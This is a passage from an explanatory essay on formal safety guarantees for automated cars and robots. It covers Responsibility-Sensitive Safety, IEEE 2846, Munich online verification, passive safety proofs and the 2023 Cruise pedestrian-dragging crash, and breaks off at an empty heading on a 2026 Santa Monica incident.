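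To be legal, the manoeuvre must meet two conditions. When it begins, it must respect the car's ordinary duties to every other road user, so a car may not swerve away from a drifting lorry if that would breach its duties to a motorcyclist in the next lane. The car must also stay within fixed bounds on sideways acceleration, forward acceleration and braking, because other drivers rely on those bounds. Mobileye says, however, that a car may veer into the next lane to avoid a crash even if this breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders.

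There is no proof that following rule 5 will prevent a crash. The lorry driver may wake up and steer back into the path that the automated car has just chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues correctly note that their proof of no collisions still holds once rule 5 is added, but that proof assumes that everyone responds properly, and if everyone did, rule 5 would never apply.

The limits also stop the car from doing a small wrong to achieve a large good. Suppose a driver swerves to save a child, comes closer to another car than the rules allow, and scrapes it. Under RSS, the driver is responsible for the scrape because the swerve was not a legal manoeuvre. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes the general objection that RSS assigns responsibility badly when a departure from the proper response helps other road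 users. The restriction is still defensible for a machine, because without it designers would have to trust the car to judge when breaking a duty to one person is worth it for another, and nobody can check such judgements in advance the way they can check a distance.

### The tailgater

An automated car is driving through a town at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, with another car 8 m behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead. The automated car brakes at 8 m/s², hard enough to stop well short of the pedestrian. The driver behind takes a second to react, then brakes just as hard, but hits the automated car 1.5 seconds after it began braking, while going 8 m/s faster than it.

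Under RSS the automated car has done nothing wrong. Mobileye states that the car in front may brake up to the assumed maximum, and that the rear driver is to blame for any resulting collision. Most courts would probably agree that the tailgater was at fault. But the automated car could have braked at 5 m/s². It would have stopped in just under 20 m, still short of the pedestrian, and the tailgater, reacting exactly as before, would have stopped about a metre behind it. RSS permits both ways of braking and does not prefer the gentler one. Compared with a careful driver who checked the mirror, the automated car has induced a collision, and its no-fault guarantee has held throughout. (Had the pedestrian been 13 m away, only the hard stop would have done, and a shunt between two cars would be the lesser harm.)

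Rule 5 does not help here. It relies on a crude prediction that the tailgater will continue at 14 m/s, so every stop short of the pedestrian is predicted to end in a crash from behind. Unless the next lane is free, the prediction therefore rules out every evasive manoeuvre, even though one would actually work.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider requiring the car in front to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, but reject the rule because duties could then conflict. In their single-lane model, each neighbour can only set a maximum for a car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest. If one neighbour requires at most −4 m/s² and another at most +1 m/s², the car stays at or below −4 m/s². A duty to the driver behind would set a minimum. A car could then be required to brake at 4 m/s² or more for the vehicle ahead and accelerate at 1 m/s²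 or more for the one behind, which is impossible.

To settle such conflicts, the car would have to consider all its neighbours together instead of one pair at a time. That would take far more computing, and the inductive proof, which works on pairs of cars, would no longer apply. RSS includes very little about the driver behind because including more would have invalidated the proof. A designer could still add a preference for gentler braking that applies only when the rules leave a choice, as in the case above. This wouldn't break any of the car's duties, but it would come with no guarantee.

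*Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up to RSS, addresses tailgating by proposing to fit human-driven cars with a system that brakes automatically whenever the driver gets closer to the car ahead than the RSS distance. Existing emergency brakes mostly rely on the time left before impact, which is a poor guide when both cars are going at nearly the same speed. A driver going 10 m/s, one metre behind a car going 9.99 m/s, is 100 seconds from a collision if neither changes speed, but has far less time if the car ahead brakes. The proposal would work only for tailgaters whose cars have the system.

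### Pedestrians and hidden road users

People on foot follow the same scheme with different numbers, and the assumptions here are much easier to doubt:

- **Someone standing in a residential street** may set off in any direction, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowing at the same rate. That takes them 50 cm, so the car must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius.
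- **Someone running at 10 km/h in a residential street** needs about 15 m to stop, according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The values they use for the standing pedestrian actually give about 5 m, so the printed figure looks like a slip. A car that entered the runner's path from further away than this distance is not responsible if the runner fails to stop.
- **Someone waiting at a red light or on the pavement of a fast road** will stay there. If they step out while the car still has room, it must brake. If it has no room, it is not responsible.

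The 50 cm circle depends on the pedestrian stopping again. A child who starts to run and keeps going covers 4 m in two seconds.

A car can follow these rules perfectly and still be in a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a search for situations in which a simulated car fails. In one, a pedestrian collides with the car's front corner even though the car brakes hard and behaves properly at every step under the RSS rules used in the test.

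A car could not drive at all if it had to assume the worst about road users it cannot see, because someone could always be coming round the corner at 200 km/h. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles keep to a reasonable speed. It may also assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this crash has no clear culprit, because the car behind made a permitted assumption and the driver who swerved was not in the collision.

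The hardest case is a child who runs out from behind a parked car. Mobileye calculates that the camera may first detect the child when the car is only 0.3 m short of the child's path. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even 5 m away from the parked cars. Mobileye considers this too defensive and proposes a rule about blame instead. Under this rule, the car is not at fault if its speed was otherwise reasonable, it did not accelerate after the child came into view, it braked until the collision, and it was on average slower than the child over that time.

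This is stricter than it sounds. A child running at 10 km/h crosses a one-metre gap in about a third of a second. A car with a half-second response time has not begun to brake by then, so it is blameless only if it was already going slower than 10 km/h. Few people drive past parked cars that slowly. But when the car does meet the conditions, the model assigns the fault to the child, and an ordinary reader may feel that blame is the wrong question. The conditions protect the child by keeping most such impacts slow.

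### A dispute over "provably safe"

In 2024 David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, used RSS to defend the idea of provably safe AI in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He proposed building the guarantee in layers, with verified system software at the bottom, then sensors with known failure rates, and then a simple, provable program that blocks any output of the driving AI that would break the RSS rules. The AI could remain a neural network that nobody fully understands. In the first version of the post, Manheim wrote that if other cars obey the law, cars built this way would have accidents only when their sensors are wrong.

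Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that this was plainly false. The road might be more slippery than the car estimates, the software might misread the lane layout, or an obstruction might force cars off the marked road. Habryka complained that RSS did not mention pedestrians. Manheim answered that the paper does cover them, and Habryka then called the treatment extremely cursory because it assumes that pedestrians follow rules too. In Habryka's view, RSS proves something about a toy world, and whether the result holds on real streets is what is in dispute.

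Manheim conceded on the wording, and the post now says that the cars will *cause* accidents only if their sensors fail. It also lists exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump out and meteor strikes. Manheim kept the main point, that safety among many actors has to mean not causing harm. If it meant that no damage ever happens around the agent, the only safe AI would be one powerful enough to control everybody.

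The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised a different problem. A car must detect when its perception is unreliable, and nobody can guarantee that it will do so for things unlike anything in its training. It must also predict the movements of toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter. Dietterich concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. He suggested that the field call its aim "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proved only if certain assumptions hold, and measure progress by how far it reduces those assumptions. Manheim liked the suggestion and changed the post's title to reflect it.

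Habryka was right about the original sentence but wrong about the pedestrians. Changing "have" to "cause" fixes less than it seems to, because in RSS a car causes a crash only if it fails to make the proper response. The car that braked at 8 m/s² in front of the tailgater did not cause the collision in this sense, even though braking at 5 m/s² would have prevented it. Dietterich's phrase is the most useful thing to come out of the exchange, although it leaves open who chooses the assumptions.

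### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose what automated vehicles should assume about other road users, but so far an engineering body has done more of this work. In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Under this definition, a design need not allow for a pedestrian leaping sideways into the road if this hardly ever happens, even though it is possible.

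The standard lists the quantities a designer must bound in each of several common situations. When the car is following another vehicle, the list includes how hard that vehicle might brake. When the car is between two vehicles, the list also includes how hard the one behind might accelerate, how weakly it might brake and how long its driver might take to react. The car in the tailgater example needed these facts, but the standard does not specify what to do with them.

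The overview gives the bounds as symbols without setting their values, and at the time it found only two such values in regulation. A German rule lets automated vehicles assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the gap in the worked example from 111 m to 123 m. A United Nations rule for automatic lane-keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. Choosing values from data is also difficult. A companion review of 30 documents found average pedestrian speeds of about 1.5 m/s at some crossings, and maximum speeds of 4.6 m/s and 12.4 m/s for people crossing illegally. The highest figure is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. If a car assumed that pedestrians everywhere could move that fast, it would hardly move in a city, but a limit of 1.5 m/s would be too low for a running child.

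IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing and checking the values, followed in April 2025. An amendment to the main standard, dated May 2026 (IEEE, 2026), adds lane changes and more types of road user. Eight companies currently vote in the working group, including Waymo, Nvidia, Zoox and Uber but not Mobileye, and government agencies sometimes attend as observers. So the firms that will rely on the assumptions are largely the ones writing them, though they also know the most about how people behave around automated cars. The standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

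According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China went further and approved a standard that uses RSS itself to define minimum distances, dangerous situations and proper responses.

### Recent tests and extensions

Recent research has mostly tried to make the model's numbers less cautious or to apply its formula in new settings. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic situations for testing automated cars, finds the RSS distances too cautious for that purpose. The most informative tests are those that a car could just survive but that its software fails, and many of these involve distances well below the RSS minimum. *ScenePilot* therefore uses shorter distances based on what is physically possible, but still treats the RSS distances as the right ones for cars on the road.

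*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, estimates the limits on braking and acceleration from nearby vehicles' recent movements instead of fixing them in advance. This makes the safe distances more realistic and less cautious. The change would be risky for a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently all morning can still brake at 10 m/s² when a dog runs out, and a limit estimated from the morning's driving would be too low.

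The response time can vary too. Some designers want to save power by moving part of a car's planning to a computer at the roadside or in a data centre, which adds a wireless delay. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adds a third state, "guarded", between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the slower remote planner but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own. Suppose that in the worked example remote planning raises the response time from 1 second to 1.5 seconds, and switching back takes 0.1 seconds. The car may then plan remotely when the gap is more than 141 m. Between 117 and 141 m it keeps its own planner ready to take over, and below 117 m it switches back and brakes. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real car, and report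 that it was safer than earlier ways of sharing the work, though the car spent less time planning remotely.

*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) also uses the formula to space air taxis flying one behind another along a fixed route, and converts the distance into a minimum time between arrivals. According to the paper, the rule gives a formal assurance of safety but no guarantee about the flow of traffic.

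## Checking each planned movement against everything others may lawfully do

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets out in advance how a car should respond to each kind of danger. In a method from a group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the car's computer instead calculates, while driving, everywhere that other road users could lawfully go in the next few seconds. The car may carry out a movement only if it can stay clear of all those places. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports a test of an early version on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents the developed method, and a doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*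 (Pek, 2020), describes it at greater length.

The checking has to happen during the drive because there are too many situations to check beforehand. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate that there are at least 10⁸², more than the number of atoms in the universe. They assumed ten other road users, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each measured quantity.

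The group calls its aim legal safety, which means that a car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The method accounts for every lawful movement by other road users and guarantees no collision as long as they obey the rules. If someone breaks the rules and a crash follows, the method guarantees only that the car was not at fault, and Pek argues that the rule-breaker must have caused the crash.

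### Reachable sets and the road they cover

A car's reachable set contains every state it could be in at a given moment, where a state includes its position, speed and direction. Sensor readings are never exact, so the calculation starts from all the states that fit them and follows every combination of steering, braking and acceleration that the assumptions permit. The occupancy set is all the ground the car's body might cover in those states. A planned movement is free of collisions if, at every moment, the ground under the automated car does not overlap anyone else's occupancy set.

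Exact reachable sets take too long to compute for something as complicated as a car. The Munich software therefore uses a simpler model, in which other road users can move more freely than in reality. The resulting sets include every movement the assumptions allow, plus some impossible ones that make the automated car more cautious than necessary.

The sets grow quickly. Suppose another car is travelling at 14 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², and will not exceed 16 m/s or reverse:

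| Time from now | Where the car may be, measured from its present position | Length of lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 to 16 m | 6 m |
| 3 seconds | 12 to 48 m | 36 m |
| 6 seconds | 12 to 96 m | 84 m |
| 10 seconds | 12 to 160 m | 148 m |

If another car may also change lanes or turn at a junction, the set of positions it could reach spreads over those roads too. With several cars nearby, these sets soon cover every lane, and no ten-second movement can pass the check. But ordinary planning software plans about ten seconds ahead, because shorter plans make a car drive jerkily. The method therefore has to let the automated car start a plan before all of it has been proved safe.

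### What the car assumes about others

Pek takes most of the assumptions from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that 78 countries have adopted. The earlier framework paper used only the first four assumptions.

| Assumption | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|
| Vehicles accelerate and brake no harder than a set maximum | A motorcyclist who accelerates harder than the designers expected |
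| They do not reverse in a lane | A driver backing up to a missed exit |
| They stop accelerating at the speed limit, plus an allowance for speeding | A driver far above the limit |
| They stay on the road and do not change into a lane that runs the other way | An oncoming driver who drifts across the centre line |
| They keep a safe distance when following the automated car or merging in front of it | A tailgater |
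| They do not endanger the automated car while it overtakes them | A driver who speeds up to stop it getting past |
| Pedestrians stay below a maximum speed and acceleration | A child who runs faster |
| Pedestrians walking beside the road use at most a strip along its edge | Someone who turns and steps out |
| Pedestrians walking towards the road cross it at roughly a right angle | Someone who cuts across diagonally |

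The proof still holds if a traffic rule is left off this list, because the car then predicts more movements and drives more cautiously. Setting a limit too low undermines the proof, because real movements then fall outside the predicted sets. The lane rule is also stricter than the law in many countries, where drivers may overtake in the oncoming lane when it is clear, so the assumed behaviours exclude oncoming drivers who do this lawfully.

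### One planning cycle

The checking software sits between the car's ordinary planner and the controls. In each cycle it goes through the same steps:

1. The planner proposes a movement, usually by assuming that others will do whatever is most likely.
2. The software computes the occupancy set of every road user nearby.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed movement from which it can be sure that the car could still get out of trouble.
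4. From there it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency movement that avoids all the occupancy sets and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.
5. If it finds one, it stores it with the part of the proposal that leads up to it, and the car may carry out that part. If it finds none, the car continues on the last approved movement and then follows the stored fail-safe trajectory.

The planner keeps proposing new movements even during an emergency manoeuvre, and the car returns to normal driving as soon as one passes the check. In most cycles the car never reaches the emergency part of its current plan, because the software has already found a newer movement that passes.

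This arrangement solves the problem of the growing sets because the check covers only the start of the plan and a short escape from it. An escape with gentle braking takes longer than one with hard braking, so the software must predict further ahead, and the larger sets make the check more likely to fail. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the resulting trade-off between more comfortable emergency stops and fewer of them.

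Pek notes that earlier methods were too slow for planners that revise their plans 20 times a second, and that many offered no alternative when a plan failed. In two examples in the framework paper, the whole check took 16 and 14 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds such a planner has for each revision.

### Why a safe plan always exists

Pek proves that a car that starts in a safe state with a fail-safe trajectory available stays legally safe in every later cycle. The proof is by induction, like the one for keeping a safe distance. A parked car already has a fail-safe trajectory, which is to stay parked. In every later cycle, the software either finds a new fail-safe trajectory or keeps the old one.

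The old trajectory remains good because the software has already checked it against every lawful movement others could make before it ends. Those movements include whatever the others have lawfully done since the check and whatever they can lawfully do next, so new observations can only rule possibilities out. The car can also follow the stored trajectory if its computer fails, since this requires no new calculations.

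A trajectory that avoids everyone for five seconds could still end at full speed just in front of a wall. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*, a state from which every possible movement eventually leads to a collision. A car travelling at 14 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop. If it is 10 m from a wall and has no room to steer around it, it is already in an inevitable collision state.

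Finding all such states is usually impractical, because the computer would have to examine every movement the car could make over unlimited time, without knowing what other people will do. Pek instead computes some of the states from which escape is certain. The calculation starts with a car at rest behind another stopped vehicle and works backwards to states from which the car can safely reach that position. It may miss some safe states, but it never includes an unsafe one as long as the assumptions hold.

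Pek treats a standstill as safe by assuming that drivers behind will obey the traffic rule against hitting the car in front, so the proof gives no protection against the tailgater. Without this assumption, the predicted sets of those drivers would eventually cover any place on the road where the automated car stopped. No stopping place would count as safe, and the car could never set off.

### When somebody breaks a rule

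If the software detects a road user breaking a rule, it stops assuming that this person will obey that rule and computes a larger set of possible movements for them. For example, it no longer assumes that a speeding driver will respect the limit, but still assumes that everyone else will.

This works when the breach comes early enough. In the framework paper's urban example, a pedestrian crosses against a red light about 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s, and the car avoids the pedestrian by following its fail-safe trajectory. But suppose the automated car and an oncoming car are both travelling at 14 m/s when the oncoming car crosses the centre line. If the automated car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 16 m and two seconds to stop, during which the other car covers 29 m. If the other driver crosses the line less than 45 m away and carries straight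 on, the cars collide before the automated car has stopped. If the other driver crosses farther away, the automated car can stop in time, but the other car may still hit it unless there is room to steer aside.

The induction also fails at this point. The software checked the stored trajectory against sets that left out the oncoming car's new path. Dropping the assumption makes the new sets extend beyond the old ones, so the stored trajectory may now lead to a collision, and there may be no safe trajectory to replace it. The thesis says the car then tries to make the collision less severe, if possible.

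### A child who runs

Pek and colleagues set pedestrians' maximum acceleration at only 0.6 m/s² in their framework paper. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s who speeds up at that rate covers 4 m in two seconds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses 2 m/s² for a standing pedestrian. A child who accelerates at that rate from 1.4 m/s to 4 m/s, then keeps running at 4 m/s, covers 6.3 m in the same two seconds.

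Suppose the child is walking towards the road and is 3 m from the strip that the car will drive over. The car is 5 m long and travelling at 13.8 m/s, with its front 15 m short of the child's path. Under the 0.6 m/s² limit, the child needs 1.6 seconds to reach the strip. The back of the car passes after 1.45 seconds, so the software can approve the movement. But if the child starts to run, they reach the strip after 1.17 seconds and hit the side of the car about a metre behind its front bumper.

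The car could have stopped in 12 m by braking at 8 m/s², but only if the software had noticed the breach within 0.22 seconds. By then the child was only 3.5 cm further forward than the limit allowed and moving about 0.3 m/s too fast. A margin for measurement error could enlarge the predicted set enough to prevent the crash, but the same error would make such a small difference hard to detect.

The theorem is still true, because the child has left the assumed behaviours. But the child may have acted lawfully, for example by running onto a pedestrian crossing, so with this limit the proof does not establish legal safety as the group defines it. Designers have to choose a higher limit beforehand, because dropping the assumption after the child starts running is too late. Raising the limit to 2 m/s², with a top speed of 4 m/s, increases how far the walking child is predicted to reach in three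 seconds from about 7 m to 10 m, and the car must slow down for more people who never step into the road.

Designers can change the limit, and the thesis adds a maximum speed taken from an international standard. Neither change helps when a child walking along the pavement suddenly turns, because until then the software assumes that the child will stay within the strip at the edge of the road.

### What the tests covered

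For their 2020 paper, Pek and colleagues recorded traffic on test drives in Munich and used the recordings to build a simulation. They chose critical urban situations and combined their safety check with different planners, including one that did not take other traffic into account. The car carried out only safe movements, even with that planner. According to the Technical University of Munich's announcement, *The accident preventers*, the software looked three to six seconds ahead and did not make the car drive any worse.

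The ignorant planner is a good test of the design because it shows that the car's safety does not depend on the planner. A manufacturer could replace the planner without certifying it again. The paper also concludes that the method could drastically reduce accidents, but that claim needs different evidence, because selected situations do not give an accident rate and people in a recording cannot react to the simulated car.

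Pek also tested the method in a real BMW, in 127 runs over two days in August 2018. The site was fenced off and the car stayed below 15 m/s. Stationary obstacles were foam dummies, while moving cars and pedestrians existed only in the software. For some runs, Pek wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. In one run, the BMW accelerated towards a dummy car, and after seven seconds the safety software took over and stopped it just short of the dummy. In another, at 13 m/s, the BMW swerved into the next lane and stopped.

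These runs show that the calculations were fast enough and that a real car could follow the emergency movements, even in heavy rain. They do not test the assumptions about people. The car's handling of measurement error also had a weakness, because the software took the standard deviation of each measurement as its uncertainty. If that means one standard deviation either side, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies outside the range about a third of the time, and a proof about states within the range does not apply in those cases.

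In another experiment, a program that had learned to drive by trial and error made lane changes on a simulated motorway with about 50 other cars, in ten runs of just over eight minutes each. It never crashed with the safety check on, and averaged 17.3 m/s against a target of 19.5 m/s. With the check off, it crashed in nine of the ten runs, after between 30 and 412 seconds. The comparison probably overstates the check's benefit because, as Pek notes, a program trained with the check does not need to learn to avoid collisions.

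Later researchers have built the same kind of fallback into other driving systems. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each part of a planner to supply an emergency movement along with its proposal, and checks the emergency movement against the worst that others might do. *SanDRA*, the system for checking a language model's driving decisions, uses the most likely movements of other cars to model how traffic interacts, and the full sets of movements they might make to ensure safety.

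### Weaker promises for robots

Robots in offices and warehouses cannot rely on traffic law, since nobody there has a lane or a right of way. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore assumes much less about other actors and guarantees less. It proves its results with a theorem prover.

Their basic promise for moving surroundings is *passive safety*, which means that the robot is at rest if anything hits it. All it asks of others is that they stay below a known top speed. They may move in any direction and may even try to hit the robot. Before accelerating or choosing a new path, the robot must be further from everyone than

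*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(½*A*ε² + ε(*v* + *V*))

where *v* is the robot's speed, *V* the top speed of others, *b* the robot's braking, *A* its maximum acceleration and ε (epsilon) the longest time between its decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far someone could come towards it while it brakes, and the third allows for the delay before its next decision.

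For a robot and a person who both move at 1 m/s, with *A* and *b* at 1 m/s² and ε at 0.05 seconds, the distance is 1.7 m. The paper prints 0.61 m, which is the value for stationary obstacles. This looks like a slip, since the speeds the paper lists for moving obstacles fit the formula. The condition can stop a robot altogether, even in a building. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is in a doorway with the nearest obstacle 25 cm away. It may move at 0.63 m/s if the obstacle is stationary, but it may not move at all if obstacles can move at 2 m/s.

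The condition could not practically be met on a motorway. If other cars may reach 35 m/s, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² would need more than 187 m of clear road in every direction. The Munich group avoids this problem by assuming that drivers stay in lanes and keep their distance.

Passive safety also permits a robot to do harm by stopping, or to "go kamikaze", as Mitsch and colleagues put it. The robot may halt directly in front of a cyclist who has no time to brake, and it still satisfies passive safety because it was stationary when the cyclist hit it. If the cyclist would have ridden on unhurt without the robot there, this is induced harm.

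*Passive friendly safety* deals with this by requiring the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. The required distance increases by *V*²/(2*c*) + τ*V*, where *c* is the weakest braking others are capable of and τ (tau) is their longest reaction time. If the person in the example is pushing a heavy trolley, takes half a second to react and slows down at 1 m/s², this adds a metre, for a total of 2.7 m. The robot has to know more about the people around it, and they must try to stop. If they could have stopped but didn't, the collision is treated as their fault in the proof.

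| Promise | What the robot guarantees | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | It is at rest in any collision | They stay below a top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others room to stop | They also react and brake at least as well as assumed, and try to stop |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids collisions while moving, but only with what it can see | They stay below a top speed, and anyone out of its sight keeps clear |

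Under plain passive safety, someone following a robot closely can force it to stop, even when it could drive away from them. Mitsch and colleagues introduced passive orientation safety partly to solve this problem. It limits the robot's responsibility to what it can see, but this leaves anyone behind the robot responsible for their own safety, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does.

The robot can also monitor its assumptions while it moves, and stop if it detects someone exceeding the assumed top speed. As in the Munich method, it detects the breach only after it has happened, but a slow robot can stop in a short distance and is usually less dangerous when stopped.

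A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot can get somewhere. For crossing a junction, this proof needs the further assumption that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because otherwise it could block the robot forever by standing in the way.

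## Two road collisions set off by other people

The proofs for cars and robots assume that the machine has correct information about who is around it, and most of them treat a standstill as safe. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped with her underneath it and then drove off, dragging her along. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a stopped SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Neither taxi created the danger, and whether it made matters worse depends on what one thinks should have been there in its place.

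### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) filed two reports with California's utilities regulator about the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one on how the company had dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, which reconstructed the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timings from both into one sequence. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

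The woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the kerb lane, where the Cruise car was approaching, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan in that lane hit her.

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
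| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car's computer orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
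| 1.83 | The car moves off again and drags her about 6 m | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

She survived with severe injuries. The police concluded that the Nissan driver, who had fled, was most at fault. The Cruise car stopped the second time because her legs were making a wheel slip, not because its software had recognised a person. Without the slip, it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

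### Three harms and their baselines

The Nissan would have hit the pedestrian even if the Cruise car had not been there. The Cruise car was in another lane, and the Nissan driver did not brake until after the impact.

The run-over is harder to judge. If the Cruise car had stayed in the garage and the kerb lane had been empty, no car could have run over her there, so by that comparison this was induced harm. If we instead compare the Cruise car with another driver in the same place, the answer depends on when that driver would have reacted. Exponent calculated that braking at the moment she entered the lane would have avoided all contact. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 m to stop, which would have left 0.28 seconds to react. People cannot react to a surprise that fast, though a computer might.

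But a human driver would have had an earlier warning, when the Nissan hit the woman. At that moment the Cruise car was about 23 m from the place where it ran her over. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at a moderate 5 m/s² would have stopped in 18 m. Exponent accepts that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. The car's camera recorded the impact, and its software had predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the woman would cross, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. Rule 5 of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, on preventing other people's accidents, would be of little use in a car that cannot recognise such accidents.

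Koopman thinks the car may also have broken the law before anybody was hurt. California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing, but the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. If that was a violation, a no-fault guarantee had already failed.

The dragging was induced harm at every baseline, because it would not have happened with an empty lane, with a human driver or with a car that stayed where it was. Exponent writes that an alert human would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. Under the American enhanced-injury doctrine, the dragging is the part of the harm most clearly attributable to the car's design.

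Quinn Emanuel's report states that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan driver. That is true, but it changes the Nissan driver's behavior and holds the Cruise car's fixed. Testing a promise never to make things worse requires keeping the Nissan driver just as reckless and changing only what the Cruise car does. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, judging the car as a superb robot when the car speeds up towards a pedestrian, as a reasonable human when it brakes late, and as an immature robot when it loses track of her. Koopman is right to object, because a car will pass nearly every time if its assessors can choose a new baseline for each second of a crash.

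### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was a way to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit from behind.

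In this case the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. If it had been one, and nobody had been under the car, pulling over would probably have done no harm. Exponent also found that the software had the wrong location for both the woman and the car (Carrier Management, 2024). The car was already in the kerb lane, so there was little to gain by moving it.

The car's bodywork had largely hidden her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person. A safety check like the Munich group's would not have stopped the car, because it cannot account for someone the software is no longer tracking.

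The car waited a twentieth of a second before setting off. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a longer analysis from 2024, notes that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to keep cars moving, because stranded Cruise taxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets. A short wait after every collision would slightly annoy many drivers, but it would avoid the rare serious injuries that setting off immediately will cause.

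### The recall and the company

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. The company said the car would have stayed still with the new version. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the old version could have led to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles.

At that rate, there would be between 3 and 27 such collisions over 270 million miles, roughly what Waymo's driverless fleet had covered by June 2026. A large enough fleet will encounter many events that its designers dismissed. Cruise employees, discussing whether a car could keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact, used phrases like "insane hypothetical". In the terms of a conditional guarantee, they had left the event out of the assumed behaviours.

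Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California on 24 October 2023. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused it of not disclosing the dragging. More than 100 employees had known about it before the first meetings with officials, but the company planned to play the full video and let officials ask questions. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in three meetings. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

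### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

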